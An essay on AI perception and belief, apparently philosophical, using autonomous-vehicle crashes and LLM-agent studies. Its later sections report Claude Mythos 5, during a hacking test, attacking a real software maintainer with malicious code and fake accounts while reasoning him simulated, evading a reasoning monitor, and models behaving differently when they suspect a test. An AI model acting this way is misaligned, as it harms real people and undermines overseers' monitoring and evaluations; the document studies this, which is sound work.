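*v* = (*x*₂ − *x*₁) ÷ (*t*₂ − *t*₁)

A single position does not show whether an object is moving. After each change of label, the system generally predicted that the object would stay still, whether or not it was moving. If Herzberg had been standing still, the system's belief that she was would have been true but insensitive, because it would have believed the same if she had been moving. With a record of her positions, its prediction could have depended on her movement. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, she would cover about 3.6 metres in 2.6 seconds, roughly the width of a lane. A system normally has to follow an object over time for its beliefs about the object's movement to track the truth.

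Having the history isn't sufficient, however. Between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds before impact, the label stayed at "bicycle" and the history was available, but the NTSB's table shows no change in the prediction that the bicycle would continue along the left lane. The system apparently gave more weight to the expected goal than to a second of sideways movement, much as vision-language models counting legs give more weight to the usual number than to the picture. This is an inference from the recorded output, and the NTSB cautions that the prediction depended on many more factors than its table lists.

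An expectation of this kind can also make true beliefs unsafe. On another night, the system might have correctly predicted that a cyclist would keep to the left lane. But Uber's operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers while the cars were driving themselves, so the system could easily have encountered someone pushing a bicycle across the road instead, and it might well have made the same prediction. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash, which shows how long such a weakness can persist before it leads to a crash like this one.

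### The same detector with and without a memory

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed and to treat crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal. Suppose Uber had made only the first change, and the old and new versions received identical readings from the same detector. Both would assign the same labels at the same moments, so they would use the same method to form the belief that a bicycle is there. But they would use different methods to form the belief that it is moving across the road, because the new version calculates from a series of positions and the old one starts again whenever the label changes. Lyons would call these different algorithms. Their reliability would also differ, most of all for objects that are hard to classify. "Perceiving with lidar" is too broad a description of the method, because it covers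 both versions even though they give opposite answers about the same pedestrian.

A system with a memory makes errors of its own. If somebody steps out from behind a parked van and the software takes the two for one object, it may expect the person to stand still because the van did. A change of label is some evidence that the object is new, and the NTSB's table notes that the system did consider Herzberg a new object at 5.2 seconds. The old rule was therefore not absurd, but it gave the label too much weight compared with the object's position. (Language-model agents often have the opposite fault and keep a belief after the evidence has changed.)

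Uber later ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. It reported that the new version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross the car's path, and began braking more than four seconds before that time. Because the classification had also improved, the test doesn't show how much a memory alone would have helped.

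If the operator took the lack of an alert to mean that the road was clear, her belief was insensitive, since the system gave no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact. Looking up would have been a better method. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

### School buses and blinded cameras

More recent failures have occurred at different stages. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis stopped or slowed for school buses with flashing red lights and then drove on too early. According to Waymo's filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release had changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes registered that it was blocking the bus or another vehicle with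 priority, and drove on because of a rule against blocking such vehicles. On this account, the car had perceived the bus and responded to it, and the faults lay in a prediction and in the order of priority between two rules. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions, and had updated all the affected cars by 17 November 2025.

The explanation may be incomplete. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA began a review of the recall on 9 November 2026 because most of the violations happened after Waymo said the update was finished. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of these later incidents, on 12 January in Austin, Texas. The car stopped for the bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active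 signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were out. Five other vehicles passed the bus too.

In that case the car, like a user, acted on somebody else's report. It had evidently detected something like a bus, since it otherwise had no reason to stop and send that question. If it then came to believe that the signals were off, that false belief came from testimony, and its sensors may have provided better evidence than the answer it accepted. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

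Investigators suspect a more basic failure of perception in Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, which relies on cameras alone. The system includes software that should detect when glare, fog or dust has impaired the cameras and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) opened the second stage of an investigation covering about 3.2 million vehicles. It lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software either didn't detect the impaired visibility or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's records showed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla's analysis found that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA has not concluded that the system is defective.

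Uber's software kept detecting Herzberg but discarded its record of her movement. In the Tesla crashes, the other vehicle was missing from the system's representation. A system that treats "no vehicle detected" as "no vehicle there" has an insensitive belief even when the road is empty, because a blinded camera can produce the same output as an empty road. The visibility software is supposed to prevent this by detecting when the cameras see too poorly for a lack of detections to be evidence of an empty road. If it fails, the driver gets no warning either. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, raises the possibility that drivers in the nine crashes did not know that the system's vision was impaired.

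Some incidents can't yet be assigned to a stage. NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car struck and injured a child near an elementary school in January 2026, but an open investigation isn't evidence that the car failed to see the child.

### What crash rates measure

Waymo's overall safety record is much better than these incidents might suggest. Waymo compiles the figures itself and compares them with an estimate for average human drivers covering the same distance in the same cities. Through June 2026 its cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver. They were in 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death (55 fewer) and 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed (357 fewer). These counts include crashes that were somebody else's fault. The figure for serious crashes implies about three actual crashes against 58 expected, so the exact percentage is uncertain,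 but chance could hardly explain so large a gap. In an earlier paper covering 56.7 million miles, accepted by the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

These are good reasons to think the cars drive safely, and indirect evidence that they usually perceive what matters. But a crash rate doesn't measure how often a system's beliefs are true. A car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to the crash count, whether or not it represented the bus's signals correctly.

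The failure rate also depends on the choice of denominator. When NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation in October 2025, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. The 12 citations in the recall report fell within about seven weeks, or roughly one for every 1.2 million miles. Most of those miles had no stopped school bus in them, so the failure rate per stopped bus must have been far higher.

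## Language-model agents that must update beliefs as they act

Uber's software discarded its record of Herzberg's movement each time her label changed. An agent built on a language model usually keeps its record, because a program adds every action and observation to a text that the model reads before it acts again. But the model can still act on what it believed earlier, even when a new observation is in that text.

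### A knife in plain view

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that carry out tasks in simulated homes. The agents receive text descriptions instead of pictures, so their failures can't come from misperceiving an image. In one example, an agent read that there was a knife on the countertop, wrote that it still needed to find a knife, and went to look elsewhere. Ignoring observations in this way was the main fault in failed runs on ALFWorld, a benchmark of household tasks.

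To find out what an agent believed at a given moment, the team added a yes-or-no question to its record, such as "Is the key currently in the box?" They then compared the scores that the model gave to "yes" and "no" as the next word:

*s* = score for "yes" − score for "no", with the record

*b* = score for "yes" − score for "no", without the record

true belief value = *y* × (*s* − *b*)

Here *y* is +1 if the right answer is "yes" and −1 if it is "no", so a negative value indicates a false belief. If *s* is −3, *b* is −1 and the key is in the box, the true belief value is −2.

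Subtracting *b* is meant to remove bias caused by the question's wording, but it can also remove part of the belief. A model may lean towards "yes" without the record because kitchens usually contain knives. If *b* is 2 and *s* is 1, the model would still answer "yes", but the subtraction gives −1, which counts as leaning towards "no". The measure therefore shows how far the record has shifted the model's leaning, and in which direction.

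Wang and colleagues checked the method by comparing its results with what agents wrote in their next thought. The two agreed in 96% of cases where the thought implied "no" and 92% where it implied "yes". The check compares one kind of verbal output with another, so it is weaker evidence about what guides the agents' actions.

The team then examined 100 cases of neglect at three moments. Before the agent acted, the true belief value was close to zero. After it acted but before it received the result, it held a strong false belief. The result should have corrected this belief, but the value rose only slightly and stayed negative. Wang and colleagues call this "belief inertia". It persisted in 95% of the cases when they cut the record to the last two turns, so the length of the text was not the main cause. Because the team selected only cases of neglect, these figures describe how neglect happens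 but can't show how common it is.

When the team added a correct description of the situation to the record, the values became positive and the agents succeeded much more often. In the team's proposed remedy, the agent writes a similar description itself. It writes what it expected to happen, compares this with what it observed, and rewrites a short summary of the situation. Success rates rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points when the team only gave these instructions in the prompt, and by 10.4 points when they trained small models to follow them. The largest gain was on unfamiliar tasks in a simulated science laboratory, where one model's success rate rose from 13.7% to 45.3%.

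The true belief value rose most when the agent wrote its new summary, but the model could then read the right answer in its own words, so the rise is less impressive than it sounds. The model also has the observation in its input when it writes what it expected, so the "expectation" is partly a reconstruction. Comparing the expectation with the observation still seems to help. The remedy had a success rate of 49.8%, while asking a larger model to reflect several times had a success rate of 46.3% and took more words.

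### Answers given too soon

An agent can also stop looking before it has seen enough. Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, tested vision-language models on games in which the agent decides when to answer. In one game, a red cylinder is under one of four cups, and the agent lifts cups one at a time until it names one as its answer. In others, it moves a small window over a large picture or searches a simulated kitchen. Before each action, the agent writes down the answers it still considers possible, such as "Possible: cups 2, 4".

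For many of these games, a simulator can calculate exactly what the evidence supports:

P(answer given observations) ∝ P(answer) × P(observations given answer)

If the cylinder is not under cup 1 or cup 3, it is equally likely to be under cup 2 or cup 4, with a probability of one half for each. Sin and colleagues counted evidence as sufficient when the most probable answer reached 95%. In the kitchens, which have no exact probabilities, they counted evidence as sufficient once the agent had met all the task's evidence requirements.

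The prompt instructed the models to answer only once the evidence identified the answer. On turns when the evidence was insufficient and the model itself listed several possibilities, it still answered 3% to 68% of the time, depending on the model and the set of games.

Ordinary reinforcement learning does not discourage this, because a lucky guess earns as much as an answer based on evidence. Sin and colleagues instead scored each action by whether it made sense given the evidence so far. With cups 2 and 4 left, lifting either one scored about 0, while naming cup 4 scored about −7.4, wherever the cylinder was. The score ignored the written line. After this training, the models answered on only 0.1% to 2.2% of the turns described above, and their accuracy was on average 17.1 points higher than that of the original models. One model's results over all the games were:

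| How the game ended | Untrained, with belief line | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, sufficient evidence | 10.1% | 36.1% |
| Right answer, too early | 13.4% | 8.0% |
| Wrong answer, too early | 72.2% | 32.4% |
| Wrong answer, sufficient evidence | 2.4% | 14.1% |
| No answer | 1.9% | 9.4% |

This model gave 57% of its right answers without enough evidence before training, and 18% afterwards. A test that counts only right answers would miss this change, which matters a great deal to whether the answers are knowledge. But when the model did have enough evidence, its error rate rose from 19% to 28% after training. The training taught the models to wait for evidence but didn't make them consistently better at interpreting it.

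### When statement, action and evidence disagree

An agent's actual beliefs can differ from those it ought to have given its evidence. The agent that overlooked the knife wrote that it needed a knife and went to look for one, so every available sign indicates that it had a false belief.

An agent that writes "Possible: cups 2, 4" and then names cup 4 need not have inconsistent beliefs, although it seems to contradict itself, as the paper's title suggests. It disobeyed the instruction to wait, but it may have been guessing, just as a quiz contestant who has narrowed the options to two may pick one without believing that it is right. If it was only guessing, it didn't know that the cylinder was under cup 4, even if the cylinder was there, because it didn't believe it. A user who sees only the answer will probably mistake the guess for a belief.

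An agent's actions sometimes fit the evidence better than its statements do. In one set of games, a trained model often listed a single possible answer in its written statement while the evidence still allowed several. It went on to answer on 32% of those turns, compared with 66% of the turns when it listed a single answer and the evidence allowed only one. The statement listed one answer in both cases, so something else must have caused the difference. The network may have represented doubt that it didn't write down, or it may have learned to take more steps before answering. If it represented doubt, the fact that it answered less often is better evidence of what it believed than its statement is.

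So neither statements nor actions always take priority. An agent can meet the conditions for belief applied to the coin-seeking agent, such as coherence and use, for one purpose but not for another. This happens to people too. David Lewis once believed that a certain street ran roughly east to west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. To explain this, he supposed that his beliefs were divided into separate bodies that guided him on different occasions. If an agent's beliefs are divided in this way, it may know something when it answers questions but not when it acts, or the reverse, so the two cases have to be assessed separately.

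### Sensitivity and adherence over several observations

The stopped clock and the X-ray involved a single look, but the cups require an agent to combine several. Suppose the cylinder is under cup 4 and two imaginary agents lift cups 1, 3 and 2, in that order. A patient agent rules out a cup only after lifting it. A stubborn agent settles on cup 4 after two lifts and never changes its mind:

| What the lifts have shown | Patient agent | Stubborn agent |
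|---|---|---|
| Not under 1 or 3 | "cup 2 or cup 4" | "cup 4" |
| Not under 1, 3 or 2 | "cup 4" | "cup 4" |
| Not under 1 or 3, but found under 2 | "cup 2" | "cup 4" |

The last row shows what would have happened if the cylinder had been under cup 2. After the third lift, both agents correctly believe that the cylinder is under cup 4, and both have conclusive evidence in their records. Only the patient agent's belief is sensitive, because the stubborn agent would have held the same belief even if it had been false.

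A third agent might guess "cup 4" after two lifts but be ready to change its mind. Its belief is a lucky guess at first and becomes sensitive when the agent lifts cup 2, but its belief line stays the same. A reader could not tell from that line when the agent came to know, or whether it ever did.

Belief inertia can also make true beliefs insensitive. An agent that tries to open a fridge then expects it to be open, and it usually is. If the agent would have ignored a message that the door was stuck, its true belief is insensitive, like a vision-language model's belief that an ordinary dog has four legs. A reliabilist might still say that the agent knows the fridge is open, because it has instrumental knowledge (in the psychologists' sense) of what its actions bring about.

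Adherence requires the agent to keep a true belief when the observations come in a slightly different order or there are more of them. The models that Sin and colleagues tested did poorly at this. On three tabletop games, when the evidence was sufficient after one step and the line named a single answer, that answer was right 93% to 100% of the time. After two steps, it was right about 70% of the time. After four or more steps, it was right only 36% to 39% of the time for two of the trained models, even though they had a full record of what they had seen. Games that take more steps may be harder in other ways, but the models evidently lose track of truths their evidence establishes.

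The hidden answer never changes during these games, but an agent in a real kitchen also has to give up beliefs that were once true. If it saw a knife on the counter ten minutes ago and someone else is cooking, its belief that the knife is on the counter was sensitive when it looked but may not be now.

### A real person taken for part of a test

An agent also needs beliefs about what kind of environment it is in, and a single observation seldom settles them. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts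 to pressure the project's maintainer. No harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the test that affected real people or organisations.

During the attack, Mythos 5 wrote that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this explained its behaviour by replaying the incident without internet access, while another program invented the results of the model's actions. The replay started from a summary of the model's earlier work, of the kind such agents use when their record grows too long. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, then either let the model continue or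 asked it about the maintainer.

Once the team had made about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. With all 16, it still attacked in every sample. When the team also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models the team compared often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question, and it was clear in just three models when the team asked only whether the maintainer was real.

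The effect of the ban shows that text in the summary could change what Mythos 5 did. The information about the maintainer changed its answers but not its actions. Its beliefs may have been divided, like Lewis's beliefs about the street, so that it believed the maintainer was real when answering and simulated when acting. Or it may have believed throughout that he was real and attacked because it was set on finishing the task. We can't tell from the attack rate alone which explanation is right.

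The model's written reasoning favours the first explanation, but it was often bad. The maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and Mythos 5 often inferred from this that the maintainer was an AI agent. A human programmer who used such an assistant would be just as likely to have the file, so it should not have changed the model's estimate. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which favoured "simulated", the conclusion that would allow the model to continue. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model tested. The team takes this as evidence of motivated reasoning, in which the goal of completing a task affects how the model interprets evidence.

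Anthropic found a similar pattern in an assessment of four other incidents, published in September 2026. Its models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Yet when Anthropic showed single results from that run, out of context, to separate copies of the model, the copies were much more likely to recognise them as signs of a real system. The model also wrote several times that its next step would work whether the environment was real or not. If so, its supposed belief that it was in a simulation did little to guide that step, and it is doubtful whether it was a belief.

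Anthropic at first explained the attacks by saying that its models believed the targets were simulated. It later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based "solely on what Claude said it believed". Another model in these incidents, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that it had permission to attack. It attacked much less often when there were clues that it did not. An unreleased research model first concluded that it was in a replica of the whole internet, then realised its mistake and stopped. When Anthropic reran this model from points in the same record, it usually continued the attack. If it also failed to realise its mistake in those reruns, the true belief it reached in the original run was not adherent.

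### Telling tests from real use

One could score a model's ability to recognise tests by its hit rate, which is the share of tests in which it says "this is a test", and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of real uses in which it says the same. A model that always says "this is a test" has a rate of 100% on both, so its answers give no information about whether it is being tested.

Järviniemi and colleagues report a larger experiment with 100 simulated hacking exercises. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in its reasoning that the results of its actions were made up. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and the other six models in fewer than 10%. Most of them described the internet services they were using as real more often than as simulated. In one run, Mythos 5 argued that it must have reached a real website because the site had a genuine security certificate, but the simulator had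 made up the certificate too.

Every exercise was simulated, so the experiment could not produce a false-alarm rate. False alarms certainly occur, as the July incident shows, and the team notes that some models say they are in a simulation during ordinary use. These cases came to light because something had gone wrong or looked odd, so they can't show how common false alarms are. Yet the rate matters enormously. Suppose a model recognises 89% of tests and one session in 100 is a test:

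| False-alarm rate | Share of "this is a test" outputs that are true |
|---|---|
| 10% | 8% |
| 1% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 90% |

If half of all sessions were tests, as might happen in a laboratory, 90% of a model's claims that it is being tested would be true even with a false-alarm rate of 10%. The same model could be very unreliable in public use, where tests are rarer.

A model may also suspect more than it writes. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that researchers examined the internal states of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, and found signs in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural tests that it suspected a test but did not write this down. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that the simulated exercises were tests of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) in only 2% of runs, but identified this purpose in 45% when asked afterwards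 what the exercises were for. Because the question itself suggests that there is something to find out, the answer may express a belief that the model formed only when asked.

This also affects what researchers can learn from tests. Anthropic's newer models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Suppose such a model behaves well only when it suspects a test. A researcher who sees it behave well in a test and concludes that it would also do so in ordinary use has an insensitive belief, because she would have seen the same behaviour if her conclusion had been false. Her belief can have this problem even if the model knows that it is being tested.

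### When "this is a test" is knowledge

"This is a test" can mean several things. In July, Mythos 5 was in a test of its hacking skill, and it plausibly knew this because its instructions described the exercise. But that didn't mean everyone it encountered was part of the test. The belief that mattered, that a maintainer it encountered was simulated, was false.

In the replay, the maintainer really was simulated, so the same belief was true. But if Mythos 5 reached it by the same bad arguments that had led it to that conclusion about a real person, the belief was a lucky guess rather than knowledge, even though the model gave reasons for it. It was insensitive, because the model would have held it even if the maintainer had been real, and it was also unsafe if the model could easily have met a real maintainer in a similar exercise. The information that the researchers added about the maintainer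 was false in the replay, so a model that rejected it for good reasons might have known that the maintainer was simulated, even while it appeared to be ignoring evidence.

A model might instead recognise a test by a clumsy detail, such as a website that returns impossible dates. If real websites never do this, the model's belief that the website is simulated is sensitive. But the belief is not adherent if the researchers could easily have corrected the dates, because the model would have taken the corrected website for real. Nozick's man in the tank had a true belief with the same defect. Test designers have good reason to remove such details, and Järviniemi and colleagues write that they are working on more realistic simulations.

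Nozick would therefore deny that the model knows, while a defender of the safety condition might disagree. If real websites never return impossible dates, the model could not easily have formed a false belief in this way, even if it would have missed a better test. In the smoke-alarm score, many false alarms are a sign that true beliefs about being tested are insensitive, and many missed tests are a sign that they are not adherent. As with the parking camera, though, an average doesn't settle whether a particular belief meets either condition.

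### Reliable output without reflection

Some philosophers would say that these conditions leave out what matters most. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that only justification a thinker can reflect on produces knowledge. A person with reflective knowledge understands the basis on which a claim counts as true or, where she doesn't, consistently evaluates the reliability of her sources. She also has a duty to meet these standards in the areas where she is competent. According to Hila, all language models do is reliably pass on information whose basis people have already established.

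Hila is mainly concerned that users who accept reliable answers without understanding them end up with less justified beliefs of their own, and that if enough people do this, society will produce less reflective knowledge. But if language models can't reflect, as the argument assumes, and knowledge requires reflection, then the models themselves know nothing, however sensitive or safe their beliefs may be.

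The claim that people established the basis for an answer beforehand fits a model that answers history questions from its training text, but not an agent that had to find the cylinder itself by lifting cups. The requirement of reflection still applies to the agent, since it might be right without understanding why its observations support its answer.

Externalists, who hold that knowing something can depend on facts the believer has no access to, think this demand is too strong. Small children know where their toys are before they can evaluate a source, and Goldman's Sam may be able to tell Judy from her twin without knowing which cues he uses. One could reply that these are cases of a lesser kind of knowledge. Sosa, for instance, distinguishes "animal" knowledge from "reflective" knowledge, which also requires a view of how one knows. On this distinction, an agent could have animal knowledge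 without reflective knowledge, and part of the dispute would be about which of them should be called knowledge.

Hilary Kornblith has raised a further objection, that reflection is just one more process by which people form beliefs, and it can be unreliable like any other. Mythos 5 illustrates this. It wrote at length about whether the maintainer was real, and it became more likely to say that he was simulated as the task went on, although the evidence didn't support this. If only good reflection counts, one has to say what makes it good. The obvious answer is that it tends to lead to the truth, but then the appeal to reflection depends largely on reliability.

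The best-known case on the other side is Laurence BonJour's clairvoyant, Norman. Norman has completely reliable clairvoyance but no reason to think so. One day he finds himself believing, correctly, that the President is in New York. Many people think that Norman doesn't know this, because from his own point of view the belief is no better than a hunch. A network that always output "this is a test" at the right times, but had no information about its own record, would be in much the same position. Goldman replied that Norman should have doubted his hunch, because he had good reason to think that people don't have such powers. A network that had information about other models' false alarms would also have a reason for doubt. But with this reply, Goldman concedes that a reliable belief can fail to be knowledge because of what else the believer has reason to think.

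Writing a belief down can make an agent more reliable without giving it reflective knowledge. In the experiments by Sin and colleagues, adding a belief line before each action raised untrained models' accuracy by an average of 3.8 points. The program kept the last line but deleted the earlier reasoning, so the line could carry a conclusion from one turn to the next. An externalist can count the belief line as part of a better method. An internalist will ask for more, because a written reason justifies a belief only if the belief is based on it. The models' actions often didn't follow what they had written.

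Making a model's statements and actions agree doesn't always help either. When Sin and colleagues also rewarded accurate belief lines, one model began to answer almost every time its line named a single solution, such as one cup. It answered on 95% of the turns when its line named one solution but the evidence still allowed several. The model acted on its stated belief more consistently than before, but the belief was often premature, and the extra reward didn't make the model more accurate overall.

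A stated belief is useful to a user if it reveals something the answer leaves out. A person who sees "Possible: cups 2, 4" next to the answer "cup 4" can tell that the answer is a guess. But accepting a false statement can be worse than having no statement. Anthropic tested whether a program that reads models' reasoning for signs of reckless behaviour would have detected Mythos 5's attack in the company's own incident. The program would have missed the attack because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.
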